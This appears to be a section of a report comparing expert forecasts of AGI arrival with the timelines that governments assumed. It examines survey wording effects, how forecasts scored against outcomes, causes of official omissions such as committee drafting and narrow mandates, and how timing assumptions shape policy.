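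*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, examines how well Europe has prepared for AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Between July and November 2025, the researchers reviewed about 300 sources, including surveys, forecasting platforms and models, then looked for shortages of computing power, data or new methods that would make rapid progress implausible. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They gave no precise prediction, but argued that the possibility was serious enough for European governments to plan for it.

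By that standard, they found European policy inadequate. The EU's AI strategies were becoming more ambitious but did not match the pace and scale of global competition, and they lacked the coordination that AGI would require. National and EU policies were also inadequate for the potential scale of disruption. European institutions had a limited view of what the most advanced companies were doing, which would make it hard to notice if a forecast was coming true. European companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

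The criticism depends on how much weight one gives the early dates. LEAP's experts implied about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2040, so most of them would have considered the RAND Europe window early. But an official who accepts that one-in-five chance still has reason to prepare, since some weaknesses Negele and colleagues list, such as the lack of computing capacity, would take years to fix.

Their main recommendation was that the president of the European Commission should order a report on preparing for AGI, modeled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. It would examine how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions and societies could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable. This is a modest request, and the report would be worth doing even if AGI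 were decades away. But Draghi's report took about a year, and governments would then need more time to act on a new one. If AI begins to outdo human AI researchers in 2027, a report on that schedule would reach governments too late for them to prepare.

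## Whether the expert forecasts were a sound standard

So far, this report has measured every gap in years from an expert forecast, most often the ESPAI's median for HLMI. If that median is unreliable, an official date that looks 20 years early may not be early. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but researchers have tested how much the answers depend on the question's wording and on who replies. Enough short-range forecasts have also resolved to show how well the same kinds of people predict AI.

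### Two questions, 69 years apart

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of the full automation of labor by 2116, down from 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. Both questions were about feasibility and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

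Differences in what came before the two questions may explain part of the gap. Grace and colleagues told people who received the HLMI question to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but gave no such instruction for full automation. Before answering the full automation question, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last and date that too. Picturing the hardest job to automate probably led them to give a late date for all jobs, though this is only a guess. The gap isn't an accident of one sample, because the dates were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys.

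The forecasts also depended on whether respondents named years or gave probabilities. The table shows the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, with those given in years first.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

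For HLMI within 20 years, one half of the sample gave a 50% chance and the other half gave 30%. For full automation within 50 years, linear interpolation between the first group's answers gives 23%, while the second group gave 10%. Respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question or the other, so the form must account for most of the difference. There is no obvious way to tell which form better reflects what respondents believe.

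Adamczewski's pooled estimate gives a probability of 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. Pooling also hides a split among experts over full automation by 2080 or 2100. He found that one cluster put the probability near zero and another put it near 100%, so no single figure represents them well.

Another result from the same survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projected the rest at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is a reason to keep HLMI as the main standard, but not a strong one, because the projection and the HLMI forecast come from the same people.

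Because of these effects, a gap of a few years between two dates means little. After curve fitting, the two forms of the HLMI question gave 50% dates 17 years apart. The White House's date of 2036 was four years earlier than the survey median of its time, which on this evidence is too small a gap to count as a difference.

The forecast probability within a plan period is a somewhat sounder standard. For HLMI by 2030, people who named years gave about 15%. People who gave probabilities implied about 7%, assuming the probability rose evenly to 10% in 2033. Both figures are low, but too high to ignore. An official who used the full-automation question instead would have found a median chance of zero within ten years, and so would have seen no reason to prepare.

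### Who answered, and who did not

A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, objected that only 15% of the researchers had replied, and suspected that those unconcerned about AI's risks had not opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that her team wrote individually to about 20,000 authors and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about risk. The 15% response rate is also higher than the roughly 10% that an analysis of 199 surveys suggests for a mailing this large, and higher than the 4% in a bigger survey of AI researchers in 2025.

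Her team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but this had little effect on the overall results because only about a tenth of those invited were women. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a date slightly earlier than 2047.

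Most of the other checks concern answers about danger. People who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else (5%). That is reassuring about the sample, but it doesn't test the forecast dates.

A more serious worry is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts filled the sample, but it also means that the 2047 date comes mostly from quick guesses.

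In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi complains that the answers contradict one another. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but thezvi argues that machines that could do everything better would be far ahead from the first day. The respondents' answer is defensible, because machines could be slightly better at every task without being vastly better. It is harder to defend the respondents who expected HLMI well before AI could do an AI researcher's job, since HLMI would include the ability to do that job.

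LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, compared with about 15 minutes for the ESPAI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, but that research used geopolitical questions. We can only learn whether the skill carries over to AI by testing it on AI questions.

### How the forecasts scored

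The 2022 persuasion tournament offers the most careful test of expert forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

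| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. One result given a 7% chance would be bad luck. Four underestimates of progress are harder to explain that way, although they are not independent, since all four resulted from better language models.

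The forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

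Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even their combined median was not clearly better than the rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rule, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake more recently. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems.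 The experts were wrong by only a handful of these, since GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

People who expected AGI soon made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through its organizers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

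| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
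| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The large error was on revenue, which respondents forecast at about half the true figure. Respondents had been given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even the correct one, combined with the fastest growth rate they commonly mentioned, would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They expected far more public concern about AI than there was.

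Benjamin Todd, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours review, did the broadest scoring of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

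Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most, but models reached 94% in September 2026. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

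Todd chose which predictions to discuss, scored himself along with others, and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His ranking is therefore a rough guide, but it puts superforecasters and experts in the same order as the tournament did. He also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the next survey, run in December 2024. Todd gives its median as about 2054, four years later than the 2023 forecast. He writes that AI had solved hundreds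 of important open problems by October 2026 and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, although formal validation of that result could take several years. If the result holds, the solution came about 28 years before the newer forecast date and less than two years after the researchers answered the second survey.

Researchers have also sometimes given dates that were too early, at least by their own later judgment. Respondents in the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates than those in the 2016 ESPAI for 15 of its 18 tasks.

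### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 question

In its first wave, LEAP described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and make a song as good as a record label's. Household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes, but scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from humans. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human programmer, write prize-worthy novels and develop cures for cancer on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one.

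One objection was that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and respondents had no option for less. A member of the institute's staff replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That answers the logical point, but a list that started so high may still have influenced what respondents considered normal. By autumn 2026, the scenario appeared to assume too little progress in mathematics, because AI had already solved hundreds of open problems, which the scenario all but excluded for 2030. This had no bearing on the scenario's dishwasher-loading robots.

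The second objection was more damaging. LEAP had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but the first sees almost no chance that "rapid" will win the vote. Treating these answers as probabilities is like reading a predicted vote share of 55% as a 55% chance of winning.

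The institute accepted this and corrected its report in December 2025. Under the new wording, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not affect LEAP's later date for AGI, because that question asked for years and an explicit probability. But it removes what looked like a direct expert estimate of very fast progress by 2030, and anyone who quoted the original 23% as a probability misquoted the panel.

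### RAND's review of the methods

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting AGI and find serious weaknesses in all of them. Experts surveyed have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, although the evidence for this pattern comes from a small dataset. Forecasting platforms react quickly to news, and Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. But platforms must define AGI narrowly enough to check whether it has arrived, and narrower definitions usually produce earlier forecasts. In real-money markets, few people want to lock up money for decades, so a rich participant with a stake in AI can move the price.

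Forecasting models based on computing power have explicit assumptions, but nobody has systematically replicated the two most influential models. Forecasts that extend past trends use real measurements, but they can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and developers may train AI systems to do well on the tests that forecasters track.

Despite these weaknesses, Sarma and colleagues consider it meaningful that forecast dates have moved earlier across methods they call independent. The methods are less independent than that suggests, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modelers all saw GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many read one another's forecasts. For further support, the review cites an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040. That assessment, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND Europe co-published, drew on the same kinds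 of surveys and forecasting platforms.

The review has its own limits, most of which Sarma and colleagues disclose. They did not search the literature systematically, and they largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue, so the review is little help in judging how likely a long stagnation is. Language models wrote most of the prose. The researchers checked it and removed invented citations, but at least two errors about the ESPAI remain.

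In one passage, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words, as the ability to do "most human professions", but the ESPAI definition requires every task. They also say that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to disregard adoption. Both errors make the 69-year gap look more reasonable than it is. They don't undermine the review's main criticisms, but a policymaker who relied on the review would misunderstand this puzzling result.

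### From short-run errors to a date for AGI

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the groups with the latest dates for AGI in 2022 also made the least accurate forecasts of benchmark results. This is weak evidence that AGI will come well before 2047, and that officials who expected it later were even more mistaken than the gaps suggest.

One problem is that forecasters who were accurate in the short run have not shared any particular view of the long run. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk by 2100. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI mentions Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress toward it, not because he expects benchmark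 scores to rise slowly. Someone with this view could predict every score in the tables above and remain just as confident that AGI will arrive late.

Benchmarks also tend to use tidy tasks with quick feedback. For this reason, Epoch AI says that a high score on RE-Bench does not mean AI can run a research project with millions of lines of code. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a reason not to treat test scores or users' impressions as measures of useful work. The revenue figures are better evidence of usefulness, and forecasters underestimated those too.

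Many of the errors also had a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Everyone who did the same was wrong on several tests at once because of a single mistake about the speed of progress. Forecasters can correct that mistake without learning how far AI still has to go.

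The scored forecasts suggest that the experts' dates for HLMI were too late, but not by how much, so they don't justify subtracting any particular number of years from the median. Still, an official in 2023 who saw a 16% chance of HLMI by 2030 had more reason to raise that estimate than to lower it, and officials usually treated it as zero.

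## Why official assumptions and expert forecasts differed

For most of the decade after 2016, officials wrote plans in which AGI did not arrive, although researchers gave it a real chance of arriving in the period those plans covered. After 2023, most documents still gave no date, but in 2025 the president of the European Commission gave one about two decades earlier than the researchers' median forecast. These differences may have different causes.

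Few drafters have described how they chose their words about timing. The most useful first-hand accounts come from members of the EU's expert group on AI, who disagreed over AGI in 2018 and 2019, and from Dean Ball, who wrote most of the White House's AI Action Plan during his four months as an adviser in 2025. Ball mostly describes how the government writes plans in general, so applying his account to AGI requires some inference.

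### One phrase for a range of opinion

A minister can't easily repeat "a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040". A drafter who has to summarise that in one sentence will tend to keep the majority view and leave out the rest. If this happened often, the sources that officials cited should show a wider range than the official wording, which could make advanced AI sound either closer or further away than those sources suggested.

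The White House report of 2016 fits the first prediction. Its main text described a consensus that left out the early estimates, and only a footnote gave the range. Von der Leyen's speeches fit the second. At the Bletchley summit, she said she did not know how close machines that can reason were, and that some people expected them in five years and others did not (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*). In February 2025 she mentioned only the people who expected something similar within a year, leaving out later estimates, and by May she presented this as what "we" expected.

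Some of the range of expert forecasts was already missing from the advice officials received. In 2016, the professional societies that advised the White House described what "most" experts or researchers thought, without giving a spread. But GO-Science gave dates from 2025 to never, and the International AI Safety Report also described the disagreement, so officials and their advisers can preserve a range when their job is to describe the evidence.

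### Memories of failed predictions

AI has been through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers failed to deliver on their promises. People who remember them have reason to distrust forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. If such memories shaped official views, official documents should cite old forecasts that predicted progress too early, and the effect should fade as AI succeeds.

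The council's 2016 footnote cited such forecasts, and in a passage that MIRI reprints, the council added that attempts to build general AI out of narrow AI had "made little headway over many decades of research". The AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery told the White House that exaggerated hopes lead to disappointment, then to a backlash against research and fewer innovations. The section therefore had a reason to keep expectations low, whenever it thought advanced AI would arrive.

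The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and worried that Japan would dominate AI, but the program missed its goals.

However, memories of earlier AI winters did not make governments cautious about AI in general. Between 2017 and 2019, governments promised billions for it, which would be surprising if they feared another winter. These memories also explain little about official positions after 2023, when officials mostly stopped calling AGI distant but still gave no date.

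### Drafting by committee

When many people must approve a text, deleting a disputed sentence is often the quickest way to reach agreement. If sentences about AGI were deleted for this reason, drafts should contain more of them than final versions do, and speeches should be more specific about AGI than texts that many people had to approve.

The clearest case is the EU's expert group, the AI HLEG, which called the section on longer-term concerns in its December 2018 draft guidelines "highly controversial". The section argued that AGI capable of improving itself might be very unlikely but could do great harm, so it was worth spending money to learn more about the risk. A footnote warned that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had been careful.

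The final guidelines of April 2019 left out most of this. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Their article draws on interviews with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had worked on the section, and other members, but includes no reply from Dignum or Floridi. Metzinger thought the scenarios very unlikely, so the dispute was apparently more about whether an unlikely event belonged in the document than about when AGI would arrive.

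Industry influence does not seem to explain this deletion, since the reported threats over the AGI passage came from academics. Half of the group's 52 members did come from companies or their lobby groups, and Metzinger blamed industry members for removing the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

Officials can also cut material after a committee has finished. When the European Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethics experts complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that "crucial issues were flatly removed".

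The clearest official date of the period, "at least decades", counts against this explanation. It passed a subcommittee and then the White House's Committee on Technology, which concurred with the report's contents, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A committee removes claims that somebody disputes, and perhaps nobody disputed this one.

The other case is the 2025 Action Plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Ball says he avoided the usual process because he feared "design by committee". Most agencies saw only the parts that concerned them until the end. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he adds that when agencies' comments conflicted, whoever was drafting the plan decided, and he was the drafter for most of the process. Yet the plan has no date for AGI. This is an imperfect test because other White House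 offices reviewed the whole text, but it suggests that committees are not the only reason dates are missing.

### Delay between evidence and publication

Officials need time to gather evidence, write a plan and get it approved, and forecasts can change in the meantime. Official dates should therefore resemble older forecasts more than current ones, especially when expert opinion is changing quickly.

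The delay inside government can be short. Ball told Statecraft that the Action Plan was about 75% similar to its final form by late April 2025, and that he then spent two and a half months working with agencies. Surveys have often added a longer delay. The White House's 2016 report used survey answers that were three to four years old.

These delays had little effect on the official dates. The ESPAI's median for HLMI moved only two years between 2016 and 2022, so at that rate a plan based on three-year-old evidence would have been off by one year. In 2016 the White House might even have taken a later view if it had used the next survey, whose median was about 20 years later than the old one's. Delay could have mattered much more in 2023, because the median had just moved 13 years in about 14 months. At that pace, a one-year delay would have put a document off by 11 years, but officials gave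 almost no dates in that period.

### Plan periods and mandates

Budgets and elections set the length of many plans, and officials have little reason to write about anything they expect to happen after a plan ends. Ball said the White House chief of staff's horizon was "like 10 days". He limited the Action Plan to steps that agencies could take with their existing powers and money. Ball wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter, that he and his colleagues looked for near-term steps that would serve long-term interests.

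If governments left AGI out of their plans because the plans covered short periods, they should have included it once forecasters expected AGI within those periods. Cognitive Revolution host Nathan Labenz remarked in the interview that the presidential term ends in January 2029, which matches many AGI forecasts. Metaculus gave roughly a one-in-three chance that its harder milestone would be reached by then. Yet Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticized the plan for omitting AGI. Even China's 13-year plan and Britain's ten-year strategy made little provision for AGI, so short plan periods don't explain the omission well.

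Mandates explain the difference better. Officials whose job is to regulate products will write about products, so AGI should come up more often in reports from advisory bodies with a broad remit than in laws. This is roughly what happened. GO-Science, the JASON scientists and the US-China Commission all discussed AGI, while the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order did not.

But people sometimes go beyond their mandate. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the EU expert group's task as writing ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Neither required a view on AGI, but some members raised it anyway. Governments also choose the mandates. Germany restricted its own strategy to "weak" AI, while the US Congress ordered a study of AGI. A narrow mandate can explain why a drafter left AGI out, but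 not why the government set the mandate that way.

Officials may also omit AGI on principle. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention when highly capable models already need urgent governance. An official who agreed could expect AGI by 2030 and still write a law only about existing systems.

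### Forecasts that do not help officials choose

Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any available policy would change that. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how AGI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. In their experience, officials seldom build forecasts into plans unless senior people tell them to.

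If this explanation is right, officials would use only advice that came with an action. Ball's account fits well. The government received more than 10,000 public comments on the Action Plan, and he found the specific, actionable ones, such as those on power for data centers, especially useful. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he had too few proposals he was confident in.

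Advice about AGI was often harder to turn into an instruction. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, named the unique nature of AGI as one of three considerations that should shape the plan. It told the government that experts disagreed widely about how imminent and severe the risks were. It therefore recommended policies that would hold up in many scenarios, which is sensible but doesn't specify what an agency should do next.

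Departments apparently used GO-Science's scenarios, which let them test policies. This supports the explanation, although a forecast can be useful even if no policy would change it. For example, cities can use the probability of an earthquake, which they cannot alter, to set building codes.

### Who gave the advice, and the fear of causing alarm

Officials who consult mainly skeptics will probably expect AGI later than officials who consult a representative sample of experts. Officials may also hide their expectations because they fear looking foolish or frightening the public. If so, the estimates they give in private or after leaving office should be earlier than their official ones.

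Much of the advice the White House received in 2016 discouraged worry about AI. In a submission that MIRI excerpted, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language unless someone could quantify the risk. It said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs" and that AGI was unlikely in the near term. The US Chamber of Commerce called fears of rogue AI a misunderstanding of the technology. The AI society AAAI did not want false perceptions of a threat to curtail research.

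Manuel Beltran of Boeing disagreed, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and asking for long-term work on its ethics. MIRI chose the extracts for their bearing on safety, so they can't show how opinion was divided across all 161 responses. Still, the council's description of the long-term risks as "speculative" is close to what the skeptics wrote.

There is less evidence that officials hid what they believed. Hibbard suspected it in 2016 but offered no proof. Ball provides some indirect support. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could publish speculative ideas every week as a newsletter writer but not in government, because official words carry so much more weight. He was explaining why the White House did not circulate an early draft of the plan, which he thought could cause political scandals, complicate trade talks or upset companies. The same concerns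 would discourage officials from publishing the year they expected AGI.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, discussed AGI at length with the journalist Ezra Klein after leaving office. The interview is weak evidence that he had a date for AGI in mind that the administration's documents left out, because, as Salvaggio (2025) points out in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, he and Klein kept changing what they meant by AGI. They began with a system that could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs.

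### Experts who may also have been late

Officials may have relied on experts who underestimated how fast AI would improve. If so, official dates would be close to the survey median and have the same errors. "At least decades" did fit the survey medians, and forecasters' mistakes on short-range questions make it plausible that both the official and the survey dates were too late.

Experts may have forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) too late, which could explain why they and officials were both wrong. It can't explain why they differed, because in 2016 the council left out the chance of early HLMI that its own survey implied.

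### Access to company leaders

Since 2023, officials have often met the heads of AI companies, who give some of the earliest dates for AGI. If these meetings influenced officials, official dates should have moved earlier, toward the companies' dates. Von der Leyen's claim about 2026 fits that pattern closely, since three of the four people the Commission cited for it were company leaders.

The US Senate also heard early dates. TIME reports that some people in the field, including former OpenAI employee William Saunders, thought AGI might be as little as three years away. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the timing "the 64 billion dollar question", and Congress did not adopt any of these dates.

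Officials may learn what a company's chief executive expects without being able to check the evidence behind it. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that after working at the White House he knew little more about what happened inside the leading laboratories than his interviewer did. Formal rules also restricted how he could ask companies for nonpublic information.

In 2016 the White House reported that private-sector experts expected advanced AI to take "at least decades", so companies did not always lead officials to expect it sooner. Officials may have given industry opinion a lot of weight throughout the decade, and industry opinion changed.

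### Did policymakers adopt the industry's dates?

Critics of the industry think company leaders had far too much influence. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people use it to justify investment, energy use and neglect of other solutions. In its view, the idea of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do little about the harm AI already causes. It also argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations used public money and authority to help American companies win. The National (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly accused von der Leyen of helping to inflate a "significant speculative bubble".

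AI Now and Salvaggio support their case with a survey of 475 AI researchers that the AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now adds that 84% considered the neural networks behind today's large models insufficient. Salvaggio also cites the 77% who would rather prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

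None of these questions asked when AGI would arrive. A researcher could expect current methods to fail and still think new ones would produce AGI within ten years. The 2023 ESPAI is better evidence for the critics, since it gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If von der Leyen meant anything like HLMI, her date was far earlier than most researchers would have accepted.

The critics are less convincing about governments as a whole. The plans that governments adopted in 2025 contain none of the industry's predicted dates for AGI. A government can give companies the infrastructure and light regulation they want without believing their forecasts, because rivalry with China and hopes for economic growth are also reasons to adopt those policies. The evidence that industry shaped policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shaped official timelines.

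Researchers also expected slower progress than occurred, most clearly in mathematics, which weakens the appeal to their views. AI Now repeats the claim that AI "cannot, in fact, create", which is hard to defend now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, but Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The researchers' record justified moving an estimate earlier than 2047, but not presenting 2026 as the expected year.

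### Which causes have most support

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence supports them and lists what each could explain. The ranking is a judgment because most of the testimony comes from a few people.

| Cause | What it could explain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase for a range of opinion | Neglect of early arrival; von der Leyen's 2026 date | Strong |
| Narrow mandates | Missing dates | Fairly strong |
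| Drafting by committee | Missing dates | Fairly strong, but mainly from one EU group |
| Access to company leaders | Von der Leyen's 2026 date | Fairly strong for her, weak for adopted plans |
| Forecasts not tied to choices | Neglect of early arrival; missing dates | Moderate |
| Choice of advisers | Neglect of early arrival | Moderate |
| Memories of failed predictions | Neglect of early arrival | Moderate for 2016, weak later |
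| Plan periods | Missing dates in short plans | Weak after 2023 |
| Fear of causing alarm or looking foolish | Neglect of early arrival; missing dates | Weak |
| Delay | Small errors in dates | Weak |
| Experts who were also late | Errors that officials and experts shared | Plausible, but does not explain why they differed |

Several of these causes can't be separated with the evidence available. In 2016, some of the White House's advisers both remembered the AI winters and expected AGI to arrive late. Their memories, their selection as advisers and their forecasts would probably each have led the council to write much the same text.

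Missing dates are just as hard to interpret. A published plan might omit a date because committee members objected, its mandate was narrow, officials feared causing alarm, or they had no useful forecasts. Comments on drafts could show which reason applied. For example, the American research plan published in 2023 doesn't show why officials dropped the phrase "decades away". An agency might have disputed it, an editor might have thought it irrelevant to research priorities, or someone might have worried about the headlines.

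## What the assumed timelines did to policy

An official date for AGI, or the lack of one, matters most if it changes what a government does. This effect is hard to establish because officials rarely say what they would have done with a different forecast. But they do give reasons for their decisions, and the order of events shows whether a forecast, a product, a crisis or a rival country's actions came first.

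### Which policies depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. They consider some worth having on any timeline: technical experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, a way to track progress, and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on a short timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the near term, or only on a long one, such as waiting to see how AI affects jobs.

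They also recommend different evidence for different kinds of policy:

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Timeline to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, even before release | The shorter of the plausible ones |
| Research, talent and computing | Nothing in particular; investment should be steady | None |
| Jobs and training | Measured effects on employment, wages and productivity | One that leaves years to adjust |

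A government can wait for job losses before it pays anyone, but it needs years to legislate for better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers can take from one job to the next. If it starts legislating only when the losses appear, the help will come too late for many people.

The same problem affects policies that are useful on any timeline. The time each policy takes roughly indicates how much it loses from a late start, though Sarma and colleagues do not rank the policies by that loss. A president can order companies to begin filing reports within 90 days, as Biden did in 2023. Governments usually need much longer to train staff who can test advanced models, to help protect those models from theft, or to negotiate a treaty, so a late start probably harms these measures most.

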